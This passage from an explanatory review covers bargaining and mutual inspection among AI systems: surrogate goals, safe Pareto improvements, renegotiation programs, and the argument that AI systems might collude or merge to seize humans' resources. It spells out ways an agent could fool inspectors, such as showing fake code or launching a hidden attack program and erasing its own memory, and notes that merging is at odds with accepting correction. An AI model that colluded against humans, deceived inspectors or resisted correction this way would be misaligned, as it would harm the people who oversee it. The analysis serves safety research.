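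Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, objects that commitment races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Yudkowsky proposes giving in only some of the time. Samin explains this with the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the split, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player considers $5 each fair and the first proposes to keep $6. The second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to propose an even split. Committing to the demand early makes no difference, because the chance of acceptance depends only on the demand.

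In some games, refusing to yield only some of the time works better than always refusing. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, each gets 2 if they cooperate, and each loses 100 if they crash. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the aggressor with less on average than the 2 from cooperating, so only 3% of these encounters end in a crash.

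The rule does much less against a threat that the aggressor can carry out with little harm to itself. In the extortion example, A would get 0 if it made no threat, so B must keep A's average gain below 0, which requires paying with a probability below 1/9. If A is already bound to punish refusal, B then loses about 49 on average, compared with 50 if it never paid. The rule works well in Chicken because a crash does the aggressor great harm.

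The rule also works best when there is a single, final offer. Suppose a proposer in the Ultimatum game can try again after a rejection. It could first ask for $9, which the other player accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if refused, for an average of about $7. The other player could refuse all later offers, but would then miss good deals whenever the proposer had an honest reason to change its offer. Two agents with different ideas of fairness will also sometimes fight even if both follow the rule.

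The deeper objection is that threateners can use the same argument. A target ignores when and how a threatener committed, to teach threateners that making threats gains them nothing. Another commenter on Samin's post points out that a threatener can likewise ignore what kind of target it faces, to teach targets that refusing gains them nothing. Cooperation among targets, for example, may break the symmetry, but other asymmetries could favour the threateners. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to avoid this trap. Kokotajlo worries about less mature systems, which may commit themselves before they can reason so well.

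### Surrogate goals

Other replies are meant to make threats less destructive, on the assumption that some will still be made. For example, someone could give an AI agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to draw threats that would otherwise target something that matters.

In the extortion example, B could make its agent care exactly as much about preventing A from burning 5 of A's own money as about preventing the 50 of damage. A can then demand 40 and threaten to burn 5 if the agent refuses. The agent is as likely to pay as before, and carrying out the threat still costs A 5, so A loses nothing by switching. But if the agent refuses and A carries out the threat, B loses nothing, and the combined loss falls from 55 to 5.

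The scheme as described gives A no reason to prefer the new threat either. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent slightly more responsive to the new threat, with a larger margin if A is unsure whether the surrogate goal is genuine. Another option is to make the agent less willing to yield to the original kind of threat. Neither version stops extortion, because B still loses 40 whenever its agent pays. But unlike flat refusal, the surrogate goal leaves A's bargaining position no worse than before, so A has no reason to race to prevent B from adopting it.

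A has to believe that the agent really cares about the burnt money, and inspection could help to show this. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can be made to behave as if it cared about burnt money, a question that comes before verification. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the matching version, the company threatens to burn the amount of money that the rumours would have cost.

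The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of them old by now. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Two other methods made responses to the burning threats match the usual responses to ordinary threats much more closely. One was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which the researchers tried only on GPT-3.5. The other divided the job into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

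1. Decide whether the message contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If it does, rewrite it as the equivalent ordinary threat.
3. Respond to the rewritten message, with no mention of surrogate goals.

The last step keeps the model from noticing that the threat is harmless and refusing for that reason.

A surrogate goal could also distort behaviour when nobody is making a threat. An agent might waste effort campaigning against an art installation in which someone burns banknotes. The researchers checked for this with 1,216 further scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models and more than 10 for simple instructions without step-by-step reasoning. With the three-step method, however, GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of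 the 101 scenarios.

The experiment shows that the behaviour is feasible in simple cases where the agent can only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that real targets have other options, such as running advertisements to counter a smear campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. They did not test whether a threatener would recognise the goal and change its threat. With the three-step method, the goal is in the software around the model, so a threatener that could read only the model's weights would not find it. With fine-tuning, the goal is in the weights, which are much harder to interpret than that software.

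### Simulated conflict

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced safe Pareto improvements for people who negotiate through representatives. The parties do not need to agree on what is fair. They keep their original demands and change only what happens if those demands are incompatible.

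Simulated conflict does this for war. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, a real war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average. A simulated war is worth 60 to A and 40 to B because it destroys nothing.

As with the lottery described earlier, each side must be able to verify that the other has bound itself to accept the result. The two sides must also agree on how to run the simulation, which may require each to reveal how strong it is. Inspection was supposed to solve these same commitment and information problems.

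Some versions need less inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely only on promises whose fulfilment can be checked afterwards, as a court checks whether someone kept a contract. In one construction, the parties play a "token game" with the same strategic structure as the original dispute but better results. In the paper's example, an outcome worth v in the original dispute is worth 0.6v + 2 in the token game. This preserves each player's preferences, including those between gambles, so their strategic incentives stay the same. It also raises every payoff below 5, so an outcome worth 0 becomes worth 2 and one worth 4 becomes worth 4.4. The parties need to trust that everyone will honour the result, but they do not have to read each other's decision procedures.

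### Renegotiation programs

A party could still refuse to join such a scheme in the hope of a better bargain. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask when each player would choose to join. They use renegotiation programs, each of which contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default. A renegotiation program follows its default if the other player's program does not renegotiate. If both programs renegotiate, they work out what outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out the improvement instead.

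In the main example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting between their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each assistant may use a program that always insists on its favourite slot, believing that the other will probably yield. Both then insist and no meeting happens, even though each program could read the other. Renegotiation programs could instead produce a meeting in slot 3.

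But the players might propose different improvements and recreate the original dispute. To reduce this danger, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance selects an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other.

They prove that, under certain beliefs, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them at least a minimum payoff. The minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one that wastes nothing. In the scheduling game this is 1 for each employer, because the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2. The guarantee is possible because a player can add fallback outcomes that raise the other player's payoff only to their own minimum, so the other player would gain nothing by bargaining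 harder to reach them.

In many conflicts this minimum is very low. When two sides divide a prize of 100, one efficient outcome gives everything to the opponent, so the minimum for each is 0. The war worth 50 to A and 30 to B already gives both sides more than that, so the guarantee does not prevent it. The guarantee rules out wars that would leave both sides worse off than total surrender. In the extortion example, the efficient outcomes run from no threat to full payment, so A's minimum is 0 and B's is −40. The guarantee would replace results of −5 for A and −50 for B with at least 0 and −40, so B could still lose heavily. In the full version of the paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general. Some beliefs that satisfy their assumptions leave players at the minimum even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

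The beliefs concern punishment. Each player must be certain that an opponent who does not renegotiate will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated the default inside it. Each must also be certain that adding the fallback outcomes will not cause the opponent to withdraw outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. The theorem shows only that players lose nothing by adding these outcomes, so it also relies on indifferent players choosing the more accommodating program. All players must know one another's payoffs, read one another's code exactly and submit their programs at the same time.

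### What remained unresolved in 2026

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda identifies a flaw in the 2025 construction. One of the construction's programs offers the fallback outcome unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively against it. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's good behaviour looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed formally that it works.

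The beliefs about punishment are also questionable. They are most plausible if players set their demands after studying each other in detail. But a player worried about exploitation might deliberately ignore the details, look only at whether its opponent uses renegotiation at all, and bargain harder against any opponent that does.

The argument also assumes that programs are submitted simultaneously, which excludes the commitment race. A system that can broadcast its commitment first may influence what others choose. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, though it needs more careful checking. The programs must also be able to verify how the opponent's program would have responded to different programs, which is harder than predicting what it will do.

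Systems may make larger demands if conflict would be less destructive, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that an opponent might impose before joining a safe Pareto improvement. The first is that the system makes the same demand whether or not the opponent takes part. The second is that it makes the demand it would have made had it known beforehand that the opponent would not take part. A system could meet the first condition but not the second if it demands 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to accept the improvement, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that this one would refuse. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

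The answer affects how early AI systems would need to adopt these methods. Surrogate goals arguably work only if a system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, because a system that will not suffer from the threats it provokes has little reason to moderate its demands. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, requiring human approval for any change to an AI's values is a reasonable safeguard, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach a human. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the risk that hasty commitments will rule them out is high enough to justify work on the problem now.

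## The case that inspection would unite AI systems against humans

Agreements based on mutual inspection require each party to inspect the other and be inspected, and humans may be unable to do either. They cannot reliably predict what an advanced AI system will do by examining it, and no AI system can examine a human's decision procedure. If AI systems can easily make binding deals that humans cannot join, the systems may settle their disputes at human expense.

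### Why humans might be left out

Suppose AI systems A and B and a human government each control 30 units of computing power. Any two of them could seize the third's share, but the fighting would destroy 6 of those 30 units. Without binding agreements, each might hold back for fear that its partner would keep everything. If A and B can read each other's code, they can bind themselves to split the remaining 24 units equally, so each would gain 12 by seizing the government's share.

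The humans could in principle prevent this by offering A more than B can. They would otherwise lose 30, while A and B would gain only 24 between them, so the humans could make the better offer and still keep part of the 30. But this bargain requires each side to trust the other. A cannot verify that the humans will keep a promise to give it a share later, and if they give it the share at once, they cannot verify that A won't join B afterwards.

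Nobody would have to program the systems to collude. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that collusion would be rational for any two AI systems that could achieve their goals more easily by working together against human interests. Such systems might also cooperate more easily than people, because they could communicate faster, reason better about strategy and use interpretability methods to work out what a neural network represents and will do from its internals.

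Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals alongside humanity, and thinks the obvious equilibrium is for them to cooperate with each other but not with humans, who cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. The systems could cooperate even if their goals conflicted. Two systems that each wanted the whole world for a different purpose would both prefer tossing a coin for it to a war that destroyed them both.

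Yudkowsky gives no model for this claim, and program games have many other equilibria, including mutual defection. The theory supports the weaker conclusion that a coalition of mutually readable systems could survive if any one member tried to cheat, and that humans could not join it on the same terms.

Some writers compare the situation to colonialism. European powers often fought each other, yet they divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. An African ruler who expected to benefit from the rules that kept peace among Europeans would have been mistaken. The comparison makes it plausible that AI systems would exclude humans from a peace among themselves. But it also suggests that inspection matters less, because a much stronger group may not need to be very united to dispossess a weaker one. Europeans could not read each other's minds, and some Spanish conquerors in the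 Americas fought one another during the conquest itself.

### How two systems could merge

The closest form of cooperation would be merging, in which two AI systems replace themselves with one successor that serves an agreed mix of their goals. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this to a merger of two companies. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company's owners must still supervise managers and staff whose interests differ from their own.

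Dai argued that merged AI systems would avoid this permanent burden. The original systems would need to check only once, while building the successor, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying which source code an existing AI is running. If so, merging would require less powerful inspection than a program game does.

A merger would have four steps:

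1. The two systems bargain over how much weight each goal will receive.
2. They build the successor in a place that both can monitor.
3. They transfer their resources to it.
4. Both original systems shut down.

If two AI systems, A and B, agreed to hand their resources to a shared successor, each might have an incentive to keep its own while the other handed over its share. They could remove this incentive by designing the successor to work only for A if B fails to transfer its resources, and vice versa.

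The successor chooses whatever maximises wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves A's goal and B's goal, and the weight w is between 0 and 1. A goal's share of resources can differ from its weight. If the successor has 100 units of resources and each goal benefits equally from every unit, the successor gives all 100 to A's goal when w is above 1/2 and all 100 to B's when w is below 1/2. The weights produce a compromise only if additional units become less useful. For example, if each goal benefits in proportion to the square root of its resources, the successor gives 60 units to A's goal and 40 to B's when w is about 0.55.

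Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes a case in which no fixed weighting of two AIs' goals would satisfy both. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, the other wants to turn at least 60% into staples, and neither cares about anything less. A successor that weighted the goals equally would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss. The successor would have no reason of its own to toss a coin, but the two AIs could require it to choose its weights that way. If it tossed the coin after the handover, the loser would have no resources left to contest the result. A merger could therefore enforce a lottery that would be hard to enforce between rivals who stay separate.

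Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single system. Minds that could not merge might each rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that they had done so. That process might stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

### Whether AI systems would still need laws

Merging would undermine one hope for human safety. The economist Robin Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. Hanson argued that people could live comfortably on their savings if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans.

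In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would not need laws to keep peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that protected humans. Trying to carry human institutions into the AI era would therefore probably be futile.

This conclusion depends on merging being easy and widespread. Systems that remained separate would still need rules about property and contracts, because even the powerful usually lose less by settling disputes through law than by fighting. But they could write new rules that covered only themselves, as the European powers did.

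### Obstacles to merging

Two systems may refuse to merge because they hold different beliefs. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe, and each can pay $1 to try one combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, so an attempt would be worth only 1.35 and it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they would rather stay separate.

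A better-designed successor would let the two sides bet on their disagreement. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan.

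*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives the general rule. To waste nothing, a joint machine must judge each party's goal by that party's own beliefs and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Alice had thought a red cake nine times as likely as Bob had, seeing one makes her weight nine times his. After three such independent observations, the ratio would be 729 to 1. A system that predicted badly could therefore lose almost all its influence over the successor, even though it had expected to gain from the arrangement. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs when they create the machine, so merging systems would have to inspect one another's beliefs as well as their goals.

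Another obstacle is that AI systems may have no explicit utility function, meaning a formula that scores outcomes. A language model does not store its goals separately, so another system could not extract them and average them with its own. Sceptics conclude that AI systems could not merge their utility functions any more than humans could. Defenders of the argument reply that two systems could agree to build a successor with compromise values without writing those values as a formula. But they would still have to check that the successor had the agreed values. Dai expected this to be easy because both systems would watch the construction. Watching may not be enough if the successor is a neural network, since today's developers control every step of training and still cannot fully predict how the finished model will behave.

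Merging is also difficult if humans can correct one system and not the other. Dai pointed out in a 2019 post that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that refuses correction or answers to different people. If the successor accepted correction from A's developer, that developer could override B's goals. If it did not, A would have removed its developer's control. This obstacle protects humans while it lasts, but Dai worries that correctable systems would lose out to rivals that can coordinate better.

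### Whether humans could join the deals

Humans might use AI systems they trust to inspect the others. *Agenda*, a proposal for trade between humans and partly misaligned AIs (systems whose goals differ somewhat from those their developers intended), suggests that each side create a trusted delegate. The delegates would negotiate inside a "negotiation box", which, like the sealed box described earlier, is meant to protect what each side reveals. For example, an AI might have to disclose that it is misaligned, and its developers might have to disclose their security measures. This would let humans take part in negotiations they could not conduct themselves, but they would first need a delegate that was loyal to them and capable enough to understand the other side.

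Other proposals rely less on reading. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers pay an AI to help make future AIs safe. They would donate the money to a foundation set up to further the AI's interests, and most of it would probably stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Similarly, *notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* favours mutually beneficial trade and discusses how humans could make credible promises.

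Such deals could give humans an advantage that the case for exclusion leaves out. Humans can make promises through courts and other institutions, which they already have reasons to uphold. AI systems planning to seize power could not enforce their agreement in court, and a single faction that sided with humans could expose the rest. But humans might refuse to offer enough. In the example with 30 units each, A would want more than 12 of the humans' units before turning B down. If the systems became much more capable than people, humans might also be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth.

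### Whether AI systems would coordinate well enough

The ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. Present AI systems cannot merge, and future ones may improve gradually and at different rates. Humans might hand over much of their control while AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than people are. If so, humans would never face a perfectly united coalition while still in charge, and they might notice power concentrating in time to respond. But gradual change can still end with humans excluded, and the warning signs may be hard to see. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that collusion generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense.

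Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, rejects the assumption that highly capable systems would inevitably collude. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that they are all in the same position. It becomes harder as the number of systems grows, as their goals and knowledge diverge, and as it becomes easier for a single defector to ruin the plan. Drexler claims only that people can create groups of AI systems in which collusion would fail, not that every group would be safe.

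Diversity among AI systems can make a secret agreement between them harder to keep. If an agreement among 20 systems fails when any one of them reveals it, and each independently has a 95% chance of staying silent, the agreement survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If all 20 are copies that make the same choice, the probability is 95%.

Mutual inspection could weaken the protection humans get from AI systems making decisions independently. Systems that could read each other might verify that every other member would keep an agreement before joining it, so their decisions would no longer be independent. The dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky therefore depends partly on whether very different systems could read one another. Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could do enough to protect the world before stronger ones arrived.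 Drexler thinks they could, by helping people plan and build defences in advance.

### Peace or collusion

An agreement between A and B can be peace or collusion, depending on who it harms. An agreement that stops them from fighting over their own computing power probably benefits humans too, but one that lets them take the humans' share is collusion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the same point about human groups: tools that help people cooperate also help criminals work together and companies fix prices.

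The paper nevertheless proposes that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation directly benefits those who take part, whereas improvements in the ability to coerce partly cancel out when everyone has them. This reasoning offers little reassurance about mutual inspection, because an ability that only AI systems have is not widely shared.

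*Should AIs be encouraged to cooperate* considers a leading AI that attacks first because it fears the AIs that will follow it. The post suggests training AIs to negotiate with each other, partly by showing them examples of AIs that merge their goals. Its author thinks the chance that a leading AI will want to attempt such a conquest within ten years is below 5%, and considers a gradual loss of human control the greater risk. The author still leans towards encouraging cooperation, but is unsure whether it would make that loss of control more likely. One commenter objects that better coordination could let millions of AI agents act as one, and that it would not protect humans unless the agents had a reason to cooperate with them in particular.

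## The case that AI systems will not be able to read one another

Sceptics doubt that AI systems will be able to understand what they inspect or tell whether it is genuine. Without both abilities, inspection cannot prevent wars, strengthen threats or unite AI systems against humans. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä reviews the ways advanced AI systems might make credible promises to one another and finds a potentially serious drawback in each.

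### Why AI systems might be as opaque as brains

Early writers on AI safety often expected advanced AI to come from a theory of how intelligence works. Such a system might have a compact design and a goal written as a formula, which another system could read. Instead, developers have made progress mainly by training ever larger networks, without learning much about how these networks work. Leskelä argues that if this continues, AI systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are.

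AI systems might even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, because they lack the evolutionary history that humans share. Two systems trained by different developers with different methods may have much less in common than two people do.

Greater intelligence may not be enough for one AI to read another. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and the worm *C. elegans* has 302, yet researchers who have mapped the worm's connections still cannot explain most of its behaviour. This comparison probably makes AI look harder to read than it is. The map leaves out how strongly the worm's neurons affect one another, whereas a copy of an AI's weights is complete, and anyone who has it can run the model. An inspector could put the copy in an invented situation, such as a safe opportunity to betray a partner, and see what it does. The test would fail if the copy realised the situation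 was invented.

AI systems have also begun to read small networks directly from their weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found that in all ten runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked out a small language model with a hidden trigger for malicious behaviour, but it never found the trigger or described the behaviour.

Opacity might be temporary. Leskelä suggests that superhuman systems could come to understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves in a more legible form, and that the benefits of being trusted would give them a reason to. Early advanced systems would then be bad at making credible commitments, and their successors would be much better. Leskelä doubts that the modular designs mentioned earlier would be enough, because the parts of a capable agent depend on each other, and the agent could use a trustworthy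 module for a dishonest purpose.

### How an agent could defeat an inspection

A more capable agent may be able to hide its intentions from a weaker one. Even two agents of similar overall ability will have different blind spots, and each could exploit the other's. According to Leskelä, one of the fundamental open questions is whether hiding an intention takes more effort than detecting it.

An agent could also defeat an inspection by changing its surroundings beforehand. For example, A could start a separate program that will attack B next month, then delete its own memory of doing so. B could then read and fully understand every part of A and correctly conclude that A has no plan to attack, even though the program would still attack.

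The simplest way for an agent to deceive another is to show it a program other than the one it is running. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, and B submits CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If A can send B the text of CliqueBot while running a program that always defects, B cooperates, and A gets 3 while B loses 1. Program games assume that this can't happen, but outside them, any source code that an agent offers as proof could be fake.

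The programmer George Hotz made a similar case in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does best by persuading the other to cooperate and then defecting, so each has an incentive to lie when sharing code. Sharing real code is also a security risk because a rival could search it for weaknesses. Hotz was 99% sure that two complex systems with limited time could not reach mutual cooperation in a single round.

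Theorists have proved that some programs can read one another well enough to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe one called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. But DupocBot is only a few lines long, and Hotz expects real AI systems to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" that nobody could prove such things about.

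Several proposals accept that the agents themselves may stay opaque and look for other ways to make their promises credible.

### An arbitrator that verifies promises

Agents that cannot read each other might build a much more capable system that can read them all. In Leskelä's version, this arbitrator would examine an agent that wanted to make a promise and report whether it intended to keep it. The arbitrator would not punish anyone and would probably have no other goals, so agents that disagreed about what the law should be could still accept it. If several agents of similar ability built it together, each could watch for attempts by the others to bias it.

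AI developers could start building an arbitrator before their systems needed it, or the systems could build it themselves after deployment. An agent that others already trusted might also offer to arbitrate in return for resources and security.

The arbitrator is worth having only if the agreements it allows are worth more than it costs. In the earlier example of a rising power, A attacked because B could not bind itself to share the second prize, and the war destroyed 20 units of value. A and B would together pay up to 20 for an arbitrator that could verify B's promise. If the arbitrator cost 1,000 to build and run, it would have to prevent more than 50 such wars to be worth having. It would also have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents it examined.

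Leskelä thinks the total cost might still be bearable because AI systems might need the arbitrator only temporarily. It would be most useful when they first began to deal with each other. Once they had made their most valuable agreements, they might gain little more from it, but they would also have less to fight over.

Such an arbitrator would help with promises more than with threats. Both sides of a trade want the arbitrator to confirm that the deal will hold, but the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is serious. The founders could also forbid the arbitrator to certify extortion. Threats made with simple automatic devices may not need an arbitrator, because the target can understand the device without help. Leskelä mentions Soviet systems that could presumably launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings alone. Such a device can carry out a threat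 but is too crude to represent the terms of a complicated trade. If AI systems stayed opaque, they might therefore lose much of the peace that inspection could bring while keeping some of the most dangerous threats.

The arbitrator must also be able to read agents that cannot read each other and, judging by the worm, a large advantage in ability may not be enough. Leskelä expects that the arbitrator would have to rely partly on each agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The agents would also have to trust the arbitrator, which might be powerful enough to dominate them all. If it were a neural network, watching its construction would not be enough to establish that trust, for the same reason that two merging systems could not be sure of a successor they had trained together.

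*building trusted third parties* proposes a way to check the hardware. Alice supplies a machine that can copy itself. In each generation, Bob chooses one copy to take apart and another to produce the next generation. If one of the two is rigged, Bob has an even chance of taking it apart, so Alice's chance of cheating successfully halves with every round. In the post's example, an honest deal is worth 1 to Alice and successful cheating is worth 5. After three rounds, cheating is worth 5/8 on average, less than honesty, and after ten it is worth about 0.005. The method fails if one side has far better technology, or if Alice can build in a flaw that passes from copy to copy and disappears under inspection. Bob also has to understand the design well enough to recognize a flaw.

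The arbitrator would learn secrets that the agents wanted to keep from each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that an AI could commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025) describes a related proposal in which people who distrust each other share private data with a machine learning model when the problem is too large or complex for existing cryptographic methods. But such arbitrators are not yet ready for high stakes. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which outlines AI mediators and adjudicators for human disputes, concludes that the full version would need more verifiable neutrality than anyone can currently provide.

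### Trust through intermediaries

Agents might be able to do without a central arbitrator if some of them already had reasons to trust each other. In Leskelä's example, A and B can read each other because they share many modules, and B and C trust each other because of their shared history. A and C cannot directly check each other's promises, but B can vouch for each to the other. Longer chains of vouching could connect agents that have nothing in common.

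B would need a reason to do this work. The Myerson value, a formula from cooperative game theory, gives a larger share of the gains to players who connect others. Suppose A and C could make a deal worth 20, but only through B. The formula gives each of the three a third, or about 6.7, even though B contributes only the connection. But a fee for completed deals gives B a motive to vouch for a partner it doubts.

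Trust also weakens as a chain gets longer. If each link is 90% reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of two links is 81% reliable and a chain of five is 59%. The method therefore works best when most agents are only a link or two apart. Copies of one model might make agreements much more easily with each other than with a rival developer's systems.

Past behaviour could supply some of the missing evidence, but only if agents cannot escape a bad record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reputation depends on persistent identity, because an agent could otherwise return under a new name. Even a long and honest record may be poor evidence of how an agent would act in a major conflict. An agent that plans to betray its partners when enough is at stake has good reason to behave well until then, and if it can eliminate its rivals, it will not need a reputation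 afterwards.

### Sending a simpler program to negotiate

People sometimes strengthen their position by sending a representative with different incentives. A company that fears a price war can appoint a manager whose only job is to keep the company in the market. A rival that knows this will expect the manager to keep fighting even when it hurts profits.

An opaque AI system could similarly send a short, legible program to negotiate for it. The two sides' programs could read each other in a sealed box like the one described earlier. This would meet Hotz's security objection, because neither system would have to show its own code to the other.

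The short story *to boldly code* describes such a negotiation. Alice and Bb each write a program to act for them. Before Bob's program carries out its part of a deal, it checks that Alice's program has shared all the relevant information and will keep its side, and that the deal is fair by Bob's standard. In Alice's view, Bob's standard is like offering her $48 of $100 to be split. Her program accepts the $48 but limits Bob's gain to the same amount, and a small penalty on both sides leaves each with the equivalent of $47.98. They lose about 4% of the possible gains because they disagree about fairness, but they still reach a deal.

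The story assumes that the programs control what happens next. A commenter on *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate* defends legible negotiators but points out that the other side still needs some reason to expect the negotiators' owners to respect the result. An agent that planned to attack could send a negotiator that knew nothing of the plan, so it would promise peace and anyone inspecting its code would find nothing wrong. Carrying out a deal may also require a capable agent, and Leskelä warns that such an agent may be no easier to read than the one that sent it.

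Agents could reduce this problem by handing over control of whatever the deal covers. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, show how this could work for an agent that nobody can inspect. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the tools its contract allows. Before each action, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock performs the action only if the proof is correct.

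In their example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family under a contract that allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating on record, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. Once the agent proves that it has booked the trip and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the agency's €300 fee without asking the family.

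The family must trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of each tool's real-world effects, but it does not need to know the agent's goals. Both parties use attestation to check which software the Airlock is running. The terms of the contract must also match what both parties intend.

This works because the Airlock holds the money and controls every route to what the contract protects. Two AI powers could fairly easily put funds or access to data behind such a barrier. Putting all their weapons behind one would be much harder, and neither could be sure the other had no weapons elsewhere. The method therefore looks more promising for trade than for preventing war.

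### Two separate questions

The sceptics' case depends on two separate factual questions. The first is whether the program an agent shows is the one that controls its actions. A ten-line negotiating program may be easy to read and still have no control over what its owner does. Attestation addresses part of this problem. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system in which agents check a cryptographic record of each other's full software configuration before working together. This record identifies the software but doesn't show how it will behave.

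An inspector must also understand the program well enough to predict what it will do. Two agents might each be able to prove that they run a published model, yet neither might know how that model would act in a crisis. Better interpretability would help with prediction, but it would not reveal that an agent had shown one program and run another. An inspector that was 90% sure it had been shown the real program, and 90% sure it understood that program, would be only 81% sure of both if the two kinds of error were independent.

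## How much must be visible before behaviour changes

Inspection usually leaves some doubt about what the other system is. CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, avoids this doubt by reading its opponent's full code. Cooperation is possible with less information, but only if the inspector can see the differences that matter.

### Changes that the inspector cannot see

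In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial inspection, each program receives a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. A rule called the transparency map determines which list the program receives for each program the other side might submit.

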